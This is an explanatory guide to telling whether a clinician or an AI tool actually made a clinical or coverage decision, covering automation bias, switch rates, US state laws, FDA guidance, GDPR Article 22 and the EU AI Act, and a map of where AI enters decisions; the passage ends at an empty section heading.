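# How to tell whether a clinician or an AI system made a clinical decision

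## What it means to say that a clinician or an AI system decided

Clinical AI is software whose output can affect a patient's diagnosis, treatment or insurance coverage. It includes formulas that score a patient's risk of sepsis and language models that write notes and draft treatment plans. Many laws reserve certain medical decisions for a clinician, but the medical record usually shows only that a clinician signed, whether after an hour's thought or a glance. An auditor, regulator, lawyer or patient's advocate has to settle what "decided" means before they can tell whether the clinician made a decision or only passed on the software's.

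Suppose an oncologist is treating a patient with declining kidney function. One AI tool condenses the patient's long chart into a one-page summary. Another uses that summary to draft a chemotherapy plan, including the dose. The oncologist reads the draft, finds it reasonable and signs it. But the summary omitted a dose reduction that a colleague had ordered three weeks earlier, and the drafted dose is too high. This invented case resembles one in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, where a drafted dose looks plausible but may not reflect local protocols, recent dose adjustments or trends in the laboratory values.

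If deciding on the dose means signing for it, the oncologist decided on it. She is the decision-maker of record, the person whose name is on the decision whether or not her judgment shaped it.

If the question is whose judgment determined the dose, the oncologist may not have decided it. The number came from the drafting tool, which worked from the incomplete summary. One way to test her part is to ask whether she would have signed just as readily if the tool had proposed three-quarters of that dose. If so, the software determined the dose rather than the oncologist.

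Asking who decided can also mean asking who is answerable. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* holds each party accountable for what it controls, so physicians answer for judgment in the particular case, institutions for testing the tool locally and monitoring it, and developers for the design of the model. By that standard, a hospital that never tested the summary tool on its own charts is partly answerable for the overdose, even though nobody in its management saw the plan.

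So the oncologist signed, the software set the dose, and the hospital shares the blame. Software can fill only the second of these roles, determining the result. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that an AI system cannot bear moral responsibility, because a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility for what it does. Even if they are wrong, a patient cannot sue a risk score or report it to a licensing board.

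### The tools, and how common they are

A risk score uses chart data to estimate a probability, such as the probability that a patient will deteriorate on the ward. An image reader marks or classifies findings on a scan. A scribe records the visit and writes the clinician's note. A message drafter proposes replies to patients' questions in an online portal. A coverage algorithm compares a request for care with an insurer's criteria and recommends or issues a decision. An agent carries out a series of steps in other software and may itself order a drug or test.

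Hospitals and practices usually record the decision in the electronic health record (EHR), the main computer system for patient records and orders. Insurers separately decide whether care is medically necessary, a check called utilization review. Review before treatment is called prior authorization, but insurers also review care during and after treatment, as KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains. Both sides now use software, so a hospital's AI may write the request that an insurer's AI reads, even though a person is named on each side.

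The best hospital figures come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analyzed a survey of 2,203 hospitals conducted between April and October 2025. Of these hospitals, 81% used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, the kind that produces new text. A year earlier, 31.5% used generative AI, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). Predictive tools such as risk scores were already in 71% of hospitals in 2024, according to the US government's health-technology office (ASTP, 2025), so the recent growth is mostly in generative AI.

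| Use of AI | Share of US hospitals, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Writing up visits (scribes) | 73% |
| Predicting inpatients' risks | 70% |
| Helping to read medical images | 55% |
| Clinical decision support | 54% |
| Drafting portal messages | 42% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Summarizing charts for nursing handoff | 33% |
| Generating prior authorizations | 30% |
| Summarizing charts when a patient moves between care settings | 26% |

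These percentages count hospitals rather than decisions, so a hospital that uses a treatment recommender in one clinic counts the same as one that uses it everywhere. The survey lists sixteen uses of AI, but none covers agents that place orders. At 72% of hospitals, at least some of the AI in use was not integrated with the EHR, so an auditor who looks only in the EHR may miss it.

Physicians' own reports give slightly lower figures. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which had 1,692 respondents in January and February, has a headline figure of 81%. That combines the 72% who said they used at least one AI tool in their practice with the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The 9% matters here because clinicians who do not know which tools are running cannot say what part those tools played. About 30% used AI to write discharge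 instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% to summarize charts, and 17% to assist with diagnosis.

The most solid source on insurers is a survey that sixteen US states ran under their power to examine companies, with answers due in January 2025. Staff of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners reported in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* that 84% of 93 health insurers used AI. Humphreys (2025) notes in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that the survey's broad definition of AI deliberately included generalized linear models, a long-established statistical method.

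Far more insurers were using or considering AI for approving care than for denying it. Of the 76 companies that sell individual plans, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorizations for approval, and 29 of them had it in production. For denial, nine were using, planning or exploring it, and four of them had it in production. These counts are rough, because only 18 companies reported having AI in production in response to a question in the same survey about prior authorization as a whole.

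In its survey, the NAIC also asked insurers how much of their AI ran without a person. Of the 84 companies that answered, 54 said none of it did. But 57 reported at least some AI that suggests an answer to a person, who then makes the decision. In that arrangement, the name on a decision is least useful for determining whether the person or the AI made it. The answers were self-reported and covered all of the companies' operations, not only coverage decisions.

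Newer figures on insurers are weaker. *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on a summer 2026 survey in which 97% of insurers were piloting or using AI. The respondents were 70 executives from insurers and care providers combined, and one of the two publishers, Cotiviti, sells analytics to health plans. The more useful figure may be that 60% of insurers said employees used AI tools that their IT departments had not authorized, because such use may leave no trace in the insurer's own systems.

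Survey results also depend on who answers. DataSpring's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chartbook Module* reported that nearly 60% of medical plans used AI in summer 2025, but only about 25% of providers, a group that includes many small practices. Its figures for how medical plans use AI are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that they come from about nine plans.

### Deference and independent agreement

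Now suppose the drafted dose was correct and the oncologist signed it unchanged. The signed plan would be identical whether she agreed with the AI independently or deferred to it. In independent agreement, a clinician reaches the same answer as the AI by their own assessment. The oncologist may have worked out a dose from the laboratory values and found that the draft matched. In deference, a clinician adopts the AI's output where their own judgment would have differed or was never formed. The oncologist may have had another dose in mind and dropped it, or had none in mind.

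Researchers who study how people take advice from software have met the same difficulty. A simple measure of reliance counts how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that this count includes both people who relied on the AI and people whose own judgment happened to agree with it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* argues that researchers must measure how people perform both before and after they see the AI's advice to separate reliance from a result that would have occurred anyway.

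The usual remedy is the switch rate, which is the share of cases in which the clinician changed to the AI's answer, out of those where the clinician's first judgment differed from it. Suppose Dr. A and Dr. B each sign 100 AI-drafted plans and leave 96 unchanged, so the hospital's records show 96% acceptance for both. Dr. A's first judgment matched the draft in 95 cases, and she switched to the draft in one of the other five, a switch rate of 20%. Dr. B's first judgment matched in only 60, and he switched in 36 of the other 40, a switch rate of 90%. If Dr. B never formed a first judgment, however, his switch rate can't be calculated.

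Deferring to an AI helps the patient when the AI is right and the clinician's first answer was wrong. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Working conditions can encourage it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag is easier for the clinician but may lead to needless and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient, justifying the decision to skip a biopsy, and facing liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

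Some cases fall between the two categories. A clinician may form a first impression and stop looking once the AI agrees. Strictly, this is independent agreement, since the clinician formed the impression unaided, but the AI's output ended the search. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that errors of this kind, called "false confirmation", occur in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Even at 5%, a matching first impression does not prove that the clinician went on to check.

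### Why the answer matters

The most direct reason is legal. Some US states allow only a licensed health professional to deny coverage as medically unnecessary, and bar insurers from leaving that decision to AI alone, as KFF describes. If the professional always defers to the AI, the law has little effect beyond changing whose name is on the denial letter. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* makes the general point that a nominal human checkpoint may satisfy the procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged.

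Liability also depends on whether the clinician or the AI system made the decision. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* notes that a physician who uses AI as decision support may be responsible as the final decision-maker who should have verified the output, and that hospitals may share liability for deploying untested tools and developers for making flawed ones. Physicians appear to worry about their liability, since in the American Medical Association's survey they ranked clear liability rules first among seven regulatory measures that would increase their trust in AI.

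Who made a decision also matters to patients, because someone who consents to chemotherapy on a doctor's recommendation trusts that the doctor considered the case. For mental health care, *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* advises clinicians to disclose material uses of scribes, decision support and automation, and to obtain consent where the law or the context requires it. Clinicians need to know what part AI played in a decision before they can describe it to patients.

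Whether clinicians independently agree with an AI system or defer to it also matters for safety monitoring. A hospital may treat clinicians' acceptance of AI drafts as evidence that the drafts are good. This is reasonable if the clinicians assessed each case themselves and reached the same conclusion. If they deferred to the AI, only the AI assessed the case, and a 96% acceptance rate is not evidence that the drafts are accurate.

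### The case that nobody decides alone

Much scholarship on medical reasoning suggests that the question of whether the clinician or the AI decided is badly posed. *A social‐technological epistemology of clinical decision‐making as mediated by imaging* argues that medical knowledge is inherently social and that technologies such as imaging help to shape it. A diagnosis draws on what the patient reports, what the radiologist sees and what the scanner can show, and no single participant has all of this information. On this view, AI would be one more contributor. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* applies the idea to design, arguing that the clinician and AI should be designed and improved as a pair because neither can reliably supervise the other. If the pair treats patients well, asking which of them decided may seem pointless.

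Laboratory tests and MRI scanners strengthen this case. Doctors act on their results every day without a deep understanding of the chemistry or physics, and nobody considers this deferring to the test. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* explains that this practice is safe because others, such as manufacturers and government bodies, are now responsible for whether the instruments work.

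The argument holds for much of clinical care, where clinician and software often both shape the result. But the comparison with laboratory tests depends on someone other than the clinician being accountable for the instrument. Toro-Tobon notes that risk scores in emergency departments are often locally developed and unregulated, and that generative AI in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated. The comparison is also weaker when software recommends a treatment, because a laboratory result such as a potassium level does not include a treatment plan.

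According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians, most of whom lack the time or expertise to evaluate AI. He wants regulators to test whether systems work safely with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples afterwards. This may well be better in the long run, but it would mean saying openly that the software decides some things, which many current laws forbid.

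While those laws stand, an insurer cannot answer that "the team decided" when a statute requires a clinician to make the denial. That answer does not settle a malpractice claim either. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* spreads responsibility for a wrong AI-supported treatment recommendation across the clinician, the institution, the software vendor, the data curator and the model developer. A court could agree that all five share responsibility in the oncologist's case, but it would still have to work out what each contributed to the overdose.

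## The legal tests for who decided

Investigators need to know what the law required a clinician to contribute to a decision before they can work out what the clinician did contribute. The rules differ more than summaries of them suggest. Some forbid an insurer to rely "solely" on AI, which almost any human involvement would satisfy. Others require a professional to review and approve the software's output, and a few require the professional's own independent judgment. A reviewer who glances at an AI-drafted denial and signs it may comply with a "solely" rule but break an "independent judgment" rule.

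Professional bodies offer little help with definitions. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* describes "human-in-the-loop", the usual term for keeping a person in an automated process, as "widely endorsed but poorly defined". The test therefore depends on the wording of each law. The first things to check are who acted (a therapist, a hospital clinician or an insurer), where, and on what date, because several of the rules below have not taken effect yet.

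### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on August 1, 2025, prohibits licensed professionals from allowing AI to "make independent therapeutic decisions". AI may not generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations "without review and approval by the licensed professional". The Act also bars AI from communicating therapeutically with clients and from detecting emotions or mental states.

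For an AI-drafted treatment plan, the investigator has to establish that a licensed professional both reviewed and approved the plan, since the Act joins the two requirements with "and". A signature proves approval but is weak evidence of review.

The Act doesn't define "review" or "approval", and it doesn't specify a method or minimum time for either. It doesn't expressly require the review to come before the client receives the plan, although a tool that sent the plan directly to the client would probably break the ban on therapeutic communication.

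The Act doesn't define "independent" either. On a narrow reading, AI makes an independent decision only when no person takes part. On a wider reading, it also does so when a therapist signs whatever it produces. IDFPR, the state department that enforces the Act, leaves out the word "independent" in its news release *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), which describes the Act as prohibiting anyone from using AI for "therapeutic decision-making". A news release can't widen a statute, but this one hints at how the department may read the Act.

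The Act probably lets a therapist use a treatment plan drafted by AI after reviewing and approving it, but there is some doubt. The Act permits AI only for administrative and supplementary support, and its examples of that support include therapy notes but not treatment plans. However, the clause on review and approval would be pointless if drafting were always illegal.

The Act's definition of "licensed professional" covers psychologists, social workers, counselors and psychiatric nurses, among others, but excludes physicians. These limits therefore apply to a psychologist who lets AI draft a plan, but appear not to apply to a psychiatrist who does the same.

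Maine's HB 2082 has stricter wording. It limits mental health professionals to administrative and some supplementary uses of AI and bars them from using it to make treatment decisions, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). A Maine therapist who carefully reviewed an AI-drafted plan might still have to show that they did not use the AI to make the treatment decision.

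### Insurers' coverage decisions

California's SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, is more detailed. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI laws, contains two limits. An insurer must ensure that its software "does not supplant health care provider decisionmaking". The software itself "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" wholly or partly on grounds of medical necessity.

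Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may determine medical necessity. To do so, that person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, the patient's clinical history.

This gives an investigator more to check than the Illinois Act does. Besides the reviewer's name and license, the investigator has to establish whether the reviewer was competent in the relevant field and considered the required material. If a reviewer denied back surgery without looking at the surgeon's recommendation, the insurer has not met this requirement, whatever the reviewer thought of the AI's advice.

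The law applies to health plans, disability insurers that cover medical care, and the contractors that review requests for them. It covers review before, during and after treatment. Yoo and Harned, in *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, call its requirements "broad and somewhat vague", and at least three questions remain open:

- **What counts as supplanting.** A physician may read the whole file and still give the AI's recommendation more weight than anything in it. The law does not set a limit on that weight.
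- **What counts as delay.** Software that sorts requests into a fast queue and a slow queue denies nothing, but the patients in the slow queue wait longer.
- **Whether AI may approve requests alone.** The ban covers denying, delaying and modifying, and the law elsewhere lets plan personnel who are not clinicians approve requests. Yet it also reserves "a determination of medical necessity" to licensed professionals, and an approval could be one. The question matters in practice, since the NAIC's survey found more interest in AI for approvals than for denials.

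In a 2024 memo, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) allowed Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits, to use algorithms in coverage decisions. Yoo and Harned explain that a plan must still follow 42 CFR 422.101(c), which requires it to consider the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. Silverboard and colleagues add that the algorithms may not rely on datasets that don't account for the patient's specific medical circumstances.

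Another Medicare regulation, 42 CFR 422.566(d), requires that when a plan expects to deny care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate professional with relevant expertise review the decision before the plan issues it. The investigator therefore needs to establish what patient-specific information went into the decision, who reviewed it, and whether they reviewed it before the plan issued it. Neither regulation specifies how far the reviewer may defer to the algorithm.

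Several states passed insurance laws in 2026, and small differences in their wording could change the outcome of a case, such as one where an insurer's physician opens an AI-recommended denial, reads the AI's summary, looks at one laboratory result and signs.

In Washington, SB 5395 prohibits insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care through prior authorization. If a clinician looked at one laboratory result before the insurer denied care, the insurer would cite that to show it did not rely solely on AI. It would have more difficulty showing that a licensed or qualified professional made the adverse determination, which the law also requires. Georgia's SB 544, effective January 1, 2027, requires a licensed provider's review and approval, so the dispute there would be over whether looking at one result counts as a review.

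Utah's SB 319 also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Silverboard and colleagues describe it as requiring the professional to use independent medical judgment, separate from the AI's recommendations and not dictated by them. Of these laws, Utah's comes closest to distinguishing deference from independent agreement. Violations of it are also the hardest to investigate, because an investigator would need evidence of what the professional would have concluded without the recommendation.

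### California's 2026 laws on care

SB 1120 does not cover a hospital's own treatment decisions, but a law California enacted in 2026 does. *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an article in Azra Bihorac's clinical AI publication Nonalgorithmic, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and SB 503 and vetoed SB 903.

AB 1979 requires a health facility whose decision-support software informs care to take reasonable steps to keep its licensed clinicians' professional judgment independent. It also bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves to a licensed person. The reasonable-steps requirement is a test of the facility, so the evidence is likely to include staffing, training, the design of the software and what happens to clinicians who disagree with it. A hospital might pass even if a physician once deferred to the AI, and might fail even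 if every physician happened to judge independently.

The ban on AI independently performing licensed functions is closer to a test of who made a particular decision. The investigator has to identify the function, confirm that the law reserves it to a licensee, and establish whether the AI performed it alone. It remains unclear whether the AI's performance still counts as "independent" if a clinician's only involvement is a routine click.

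SB 503 requires developers and deployers to identify, document and mitigate certain risks of bias. It does not provide a test for who made a decision, though its requirements may matter a great deal to a patient.

SB 903 would have allowed AI to score a mental health screening questionnaire but required professional judgment to interpret the result. For example, the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3. Adding the answers to get 14 is scoring, while concluding that a recently bereaved patient with that score has a depressive disorder is interpretation. It's less obvious whether labeling a score of 14 "moderate", as a published table does, is scoring or interpretation.

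Newsom objected to the breadth of SB 903's restrictions, including the requirement for direct approval of routine screening determinations, and invited further work on preserving professional judgment. An investigator therefore can't rely on the line SB 903 drew as law. He also vetoed AB 2575, which dealt with clinicians who override decision support. The same question could arise under AB 1979 if a facility lets AI interpret questionnaires and someone argues that interpretation is reserved for clinicians.

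### Whether a clinician can review the software's reasoning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device and leaves other software outside device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on January 29, 2026, explains where it draws the boundary. By statute, software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

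1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as chart data or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on them.

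The fourth criterion applies to a product and its intended use, so it doesn't establish who made a particular decision. Whether a product meets it depends on what information the software and its labeling give the clinician. FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, what data the developer used, and which inputs the tool needs. It also recommends that the output show relevant information about the patient, including missing or unexpected data.

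In the oncologist's case from the previous section, the chart summary omitted a dose reduction. The FDA advises that recommendations should rest on inputs that do not omit material information. The oncologist had little chance of noticing the omission if the drafting tool showed only its proposed dose and a confidently worded rationale, but a better chance if it listed the orders it had used.

FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. Software that estimates a patient's long-term cardiovascular risk may not be regulated, while software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is a device. The National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe many health care settings. FDA also considers how automated the software is, because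 it says automation bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to miss something because the software did not prompt them.

FDA's examples include a tool that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the patient's diagnosis, other conditions, age, sex and preferences, which a clinician is supposed to review, revise and finalize. A tool that gives one specific answer would normally fail the third criterion, but FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. If the treatment-planning tool also analyzes brain scans, FDA will oversee it as a device.

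The guidance gives examples of "only one option" but no procedure for deciding when the phrase applies. Oncologists might defend several doses for a patient with declining kidney function, so a tool that drafts a single dose could well count as a device.

Neither result shows who made a particular decision. A developer can satisfy the fourth criterion with a good explanation screen that no clinician opens. The guidance is also non-binding, although the statute behind it is law. An investigator can still use a developer's claim that its product is not a device. That claim assumes clinicians can review the basis of each recommendation, and a hospital undermines this assumption if it gives them only 20 seconds to do so.

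### Automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone treatment or coverage would normally have such an effect, unlike drafting an appointment reminder. The article has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorize. If the decision uses health data, these exceptions apply only with explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law, and the organization must have suitable safeguards.

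The investigator has to establish whether a person really influenced the decision. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. On that view, a routine signature would not exempt a decision from Article 22.

The EU Court of Justice went further on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

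The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could avoid explaining by saying it had decided nothing.

Similarly, if a vendor's software scores claims and a health insurer's staff refuse almost every claim with a low score, the scoring may be the decision, even though an employee signs each refusal. An investigator would need to know how often the outcome matched the score and why, since staff who assessed the claims themselves might have reached the same results.

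It is less clear how far the ruling applies to treatment. The case concerned a contract, and a physician who follows a risk score is not usually deciding whether to enter one. The Court also did not quantify "strongly". Still, the ruling makes it risky for a European hospital to assume that a human signature puts an AI's output outside Article 22. It does not bind American courts interpreting "solely" in a state insurance law.

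The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

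An investigator can use the software's design, training records and job descriptions to check whether these duties were met. But the duties mostly concern whether a person could intervene. A trained physician with a working override button might accept every recommendation unread, and Article 14 does not specify how much attention each output needs.

These duties do not apply yet, and older guides may give the wrong dates. Sheppard's *Healthy AI*, a law firm's review of 2025, has high-risk requirements generally starting on August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has since postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are:

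- **December 2, 2027**, for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage and risk assessment for health insurance.
- **August 2, 2028**, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices that need an outside assessment.

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, so for a decision made in 2026 it is the EU rule to start with.

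### Utah's draft definition of meaningful review

None of the rules so far specifies what a reviewer must do for a review to count. Utah may become an exception. On November 24, 2026, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, working with Representative Dave Shallenberger, posted draft language called "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance" for the 2027 legislative session. The draft has no bill number, and the office describes it as "not set in stone", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

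The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* describes the office's aim as placing liability "where the real decision was made", not simply on the most obvious person. In a hospital, that person is usually the one who signed.

The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes by what the system does before a clinician decides:

- **Assistive** systems draft notes or suggest diagnoses, for example. They take no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision".
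- **Directive** systems carry out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol.
- **Integrated autonomous** systems diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review".

Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate in Utah only under a regulatory mitigation agreement. This is a temporary contract between the company, the AI office and the agency that regulates the activity, and it requires regular audits of the company.

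For a review to be meaningful under the draft, a licensed provider must assess "the specific output for the specific individual". The provider must do so before the patient receives the output, and must have authority to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic lists five practices that would not count:

1. Checking only a sample of the outputs.
2. Checking an output after it has reached the patient.
3. Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete.
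4. Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it.
5. Review by a clinician with too little time or information to judge each output, or with too many outputs to get through.

Sampling can show how often a system is wrong, but nobody has assessed the cases outside the sample. Late review may help later patients, but not the one already treated. A completeness check would have missed the oncologist's overdose because the dose field was filled in. If an order goes through automatically after ten minutes, the record is the same whether the clinician agreed with it or was away.

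The fifth practice is the most ambitious because it makes working conditions part of the legal test. The other four depend mainly on how the hospital set up the process, which an investigator can often learn from software settings and written procedures. For the fifth, the investigator also has to find out how many outputs the clinician had to review that day, how much time each one required, and what the screen showed.

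Utah already lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew certain prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system can prescribe autonomously. After that, the pilot randomly samples about 10% of prescriptions for safety review. Of 1,000 later renewals, about 900 would therefore get no such review, and the sampling of the other 100 would not count as meaningful review under the draft's definition. Because the pilot already runs under a mitigation agreement, the draft would not necessarily stop it.

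The draft leaves some cases difficult to classify. Suppose a hospital's software drafts treatment plans and a physician must click "approve" on each one. The click looks like an affirmative decision, which would make the software assistive. But if the physician has 200 plans to approve in an hour, the review isn't meaningful, and the hospital might be running an integrated autonomous system without the agreement it needs. It is arguable whether a drafting tool "treats" anyone when a person still has to click. If it does, the same software could change class depending on how busy the physician is.

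The fifth practice does not obviously cover a physician who had plenty of time but did not look at the output. She would have to fail the main definition instead, because she never evaluated the specific output. A physician who evaluates the output properly may still be swayed by it, so meaningful review is a lower standard than the independent judgment that Utah's SB 319 will require of insurers' reviewers, who must reach a conclusion separate from the AI's.

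What counts as "too little" time would probably still have to be decided on the evidence. A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce, but clinicians could meet it by leaving the screen open, and requiring the same time for a repeat prescription and a chemotherapy plan would make little sense.

### One plan approved in 20 seconds

Suppose that in December 2026 a licensed psychologist opens an AI-drafted treatment plan for a patient with depression and approves it unchanged 20 seconds later. Nothing else about the review is known. Each row assumes the clinic is where the rule applies or would apply.

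| Rule | Does it cover this plan? | Result of the 20-second approval |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Yes | **Uncertain.** She approved the plan, but the law does not define the review it also requires. |
| California SB 1120 | **Does not apply.** This is not an insurer's coverage decision. | None. For an AI-drafted denial, the issue would be whether a competent reviewer considered the required material. |
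| Medicare Advantage rules | **Does not apply**, for the same reason. | None. |
| 2026 insurance laws in Washington, Georgia and Utah | **Does not apply**, for the same reason. | None. |
| California AB 1979 | **Uncertain.** It depends on whether the clinic is a covered health facility and whether the law is in effect. | **Uncertain.** The facility's steps to preserve her judgment matter as well as her own conduct. |
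| California SB 903 | **Does not apply.** The governor vetoed it. | None. |
| FDA guidance | It covers the software, not her approval. | **Does not settle who decided.** If the tool's design allows only 20 seconds for review, it may be a device. |
| GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | Probably, if the plan significantly affects the patient. | **Uncertain.** A token approval may leave the decision "solely" automated, but SCHUFA concerned a contract. |
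| EU AI Act oversight duties | **Does not apply yet.** The likely date is August 2, 2028, if the tool is a medical device that needs outside assessment. | None yet. Later, her training and her ability to override the tool would matter. |
| Utah draft | **Does not apply.** It is not law. | If enacted, **probably not meaningful review** if her workload allowed only 20 seconds. **Uncertain** if she had more time and already knew the case well. |

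## Mapping where AI enters a clinical decision

Once investigators know what the law required of the clinician, they need to find every point where software could have influenced the decision. A clinical decision is a series of smaller steps, and only one of them is signed. It helps to work backwards from the finished act, such as a prescription that reached the pharmacy. The map should describe the system as it was on the day of the decision, because settings and software versions change.

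| Step | What AI can do | What is left to the clinician | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what information the clinician sees | Rank patients, search the chart, push some results down the list | Looking beyond the screen | Vendor: which records can the tool not read? |
| Summarizing | Condense a chart or write up a visit | Comparing the summary with the originals | Vendor: does each statement link to its source? |
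| Proposing an answer | Suggest a diagnosis, a dose or a denial | Forming a judgment, ideally before seeing the suggestion | Staff: when does the suggestion appear? |
| Setting a default | Preselect an order or a length of treatment | Noticing the default and changing it | IT: what happens if the clinician does nothing? |
| Approving | Bundle items for one signature, or approve routine cases itself | Accepting, changing or rejecting | Staff: how many approvals arrive in a shift? |
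| Carrying out | Send the order, message or denial | Stopping it in time | Vendor: which actions can run without a click? |
| Checking afterwards | Screen completed cases and flag problems | Reviewing cases and correcting harm | Compliance: does anyone review cases the AI did not flag? |

Vendors, the IT department and front-line staff should be asked separately where AI enters a decision. The vendor knows what the product can do, and IT knows which features the hospital turned on, but only the staff know how the product is used, such as whether people click "accept all" at the end of a shift. Staff may still leave out tools they don't know are running.

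The most important question to ask is what happens if the clinician does nothing. If a drafted order waits for a signature, the clinician decides whether it goes out. If the software sends the order at noon unless someone cancels it, the patient can be treated without any action by the clinician.

### Why the boundary is often unclear

AI can shape a decision before anyone sees a recommendation. Suppose software ranks 40 discharged patients by their risk of returning to the hospital, and a nurse has time to call the top 25. The ranking determines who gets a call, and the patient ranked 38th doesn't get one. But the software never recommends against calling that patient, so the nurse has nothing to override and the chart contains no decision to examine.

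A single decision can also depend on several tools. In the oncologist's case, the overdose began when the summary tool left out information. An auditor who tested only the drafting tool might find that it handled its input correctly. The map therefore has to show which tool's output became another tool's input, even when one tool belongs to a hospital and the other to an insurer.

Teams share decisions too. A resident may accept an AI-drafted order, a pharmacist may check it for interactions, and a senior physician may countersign it the next morning. Each can reasonably believe that one of the others judged whether the patient needed the drug. Investigators should ask each person what they looked at as well as whether they approved the order.

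Agents make this harder because they act in many steps. Suppose an agent detects a low potassium result, chooses a supplement and a dose, books a repeat test, drafts a message to the patient, then shows the physician a single button marked "approve follow-up". The agent chose the dose several steps before showing that button, and the physician could have changed the dose only if the screen displayed it and let them edit it separately.

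Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The participants contrasted tools that assist a decision with agents that organize the work around it. They expected to hand over actions to agents while keeping responsibility, and to spend some of the time saved monitoring the agents and handling exceptions. Because the participants were volunteers describing largely what they anticipated, the interviews are better evidence of where to look for AI's involvement in a decision than of how agents affect care.

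Regulators have not settled the boundary between autonomous and assistive AI either. In slides for the medical licensing board's AI work group, the State of Utah listed it as a regulatory gap, along with the boundaries between a pilot, a deployment and an experiment.

### How control moves without a change of policy

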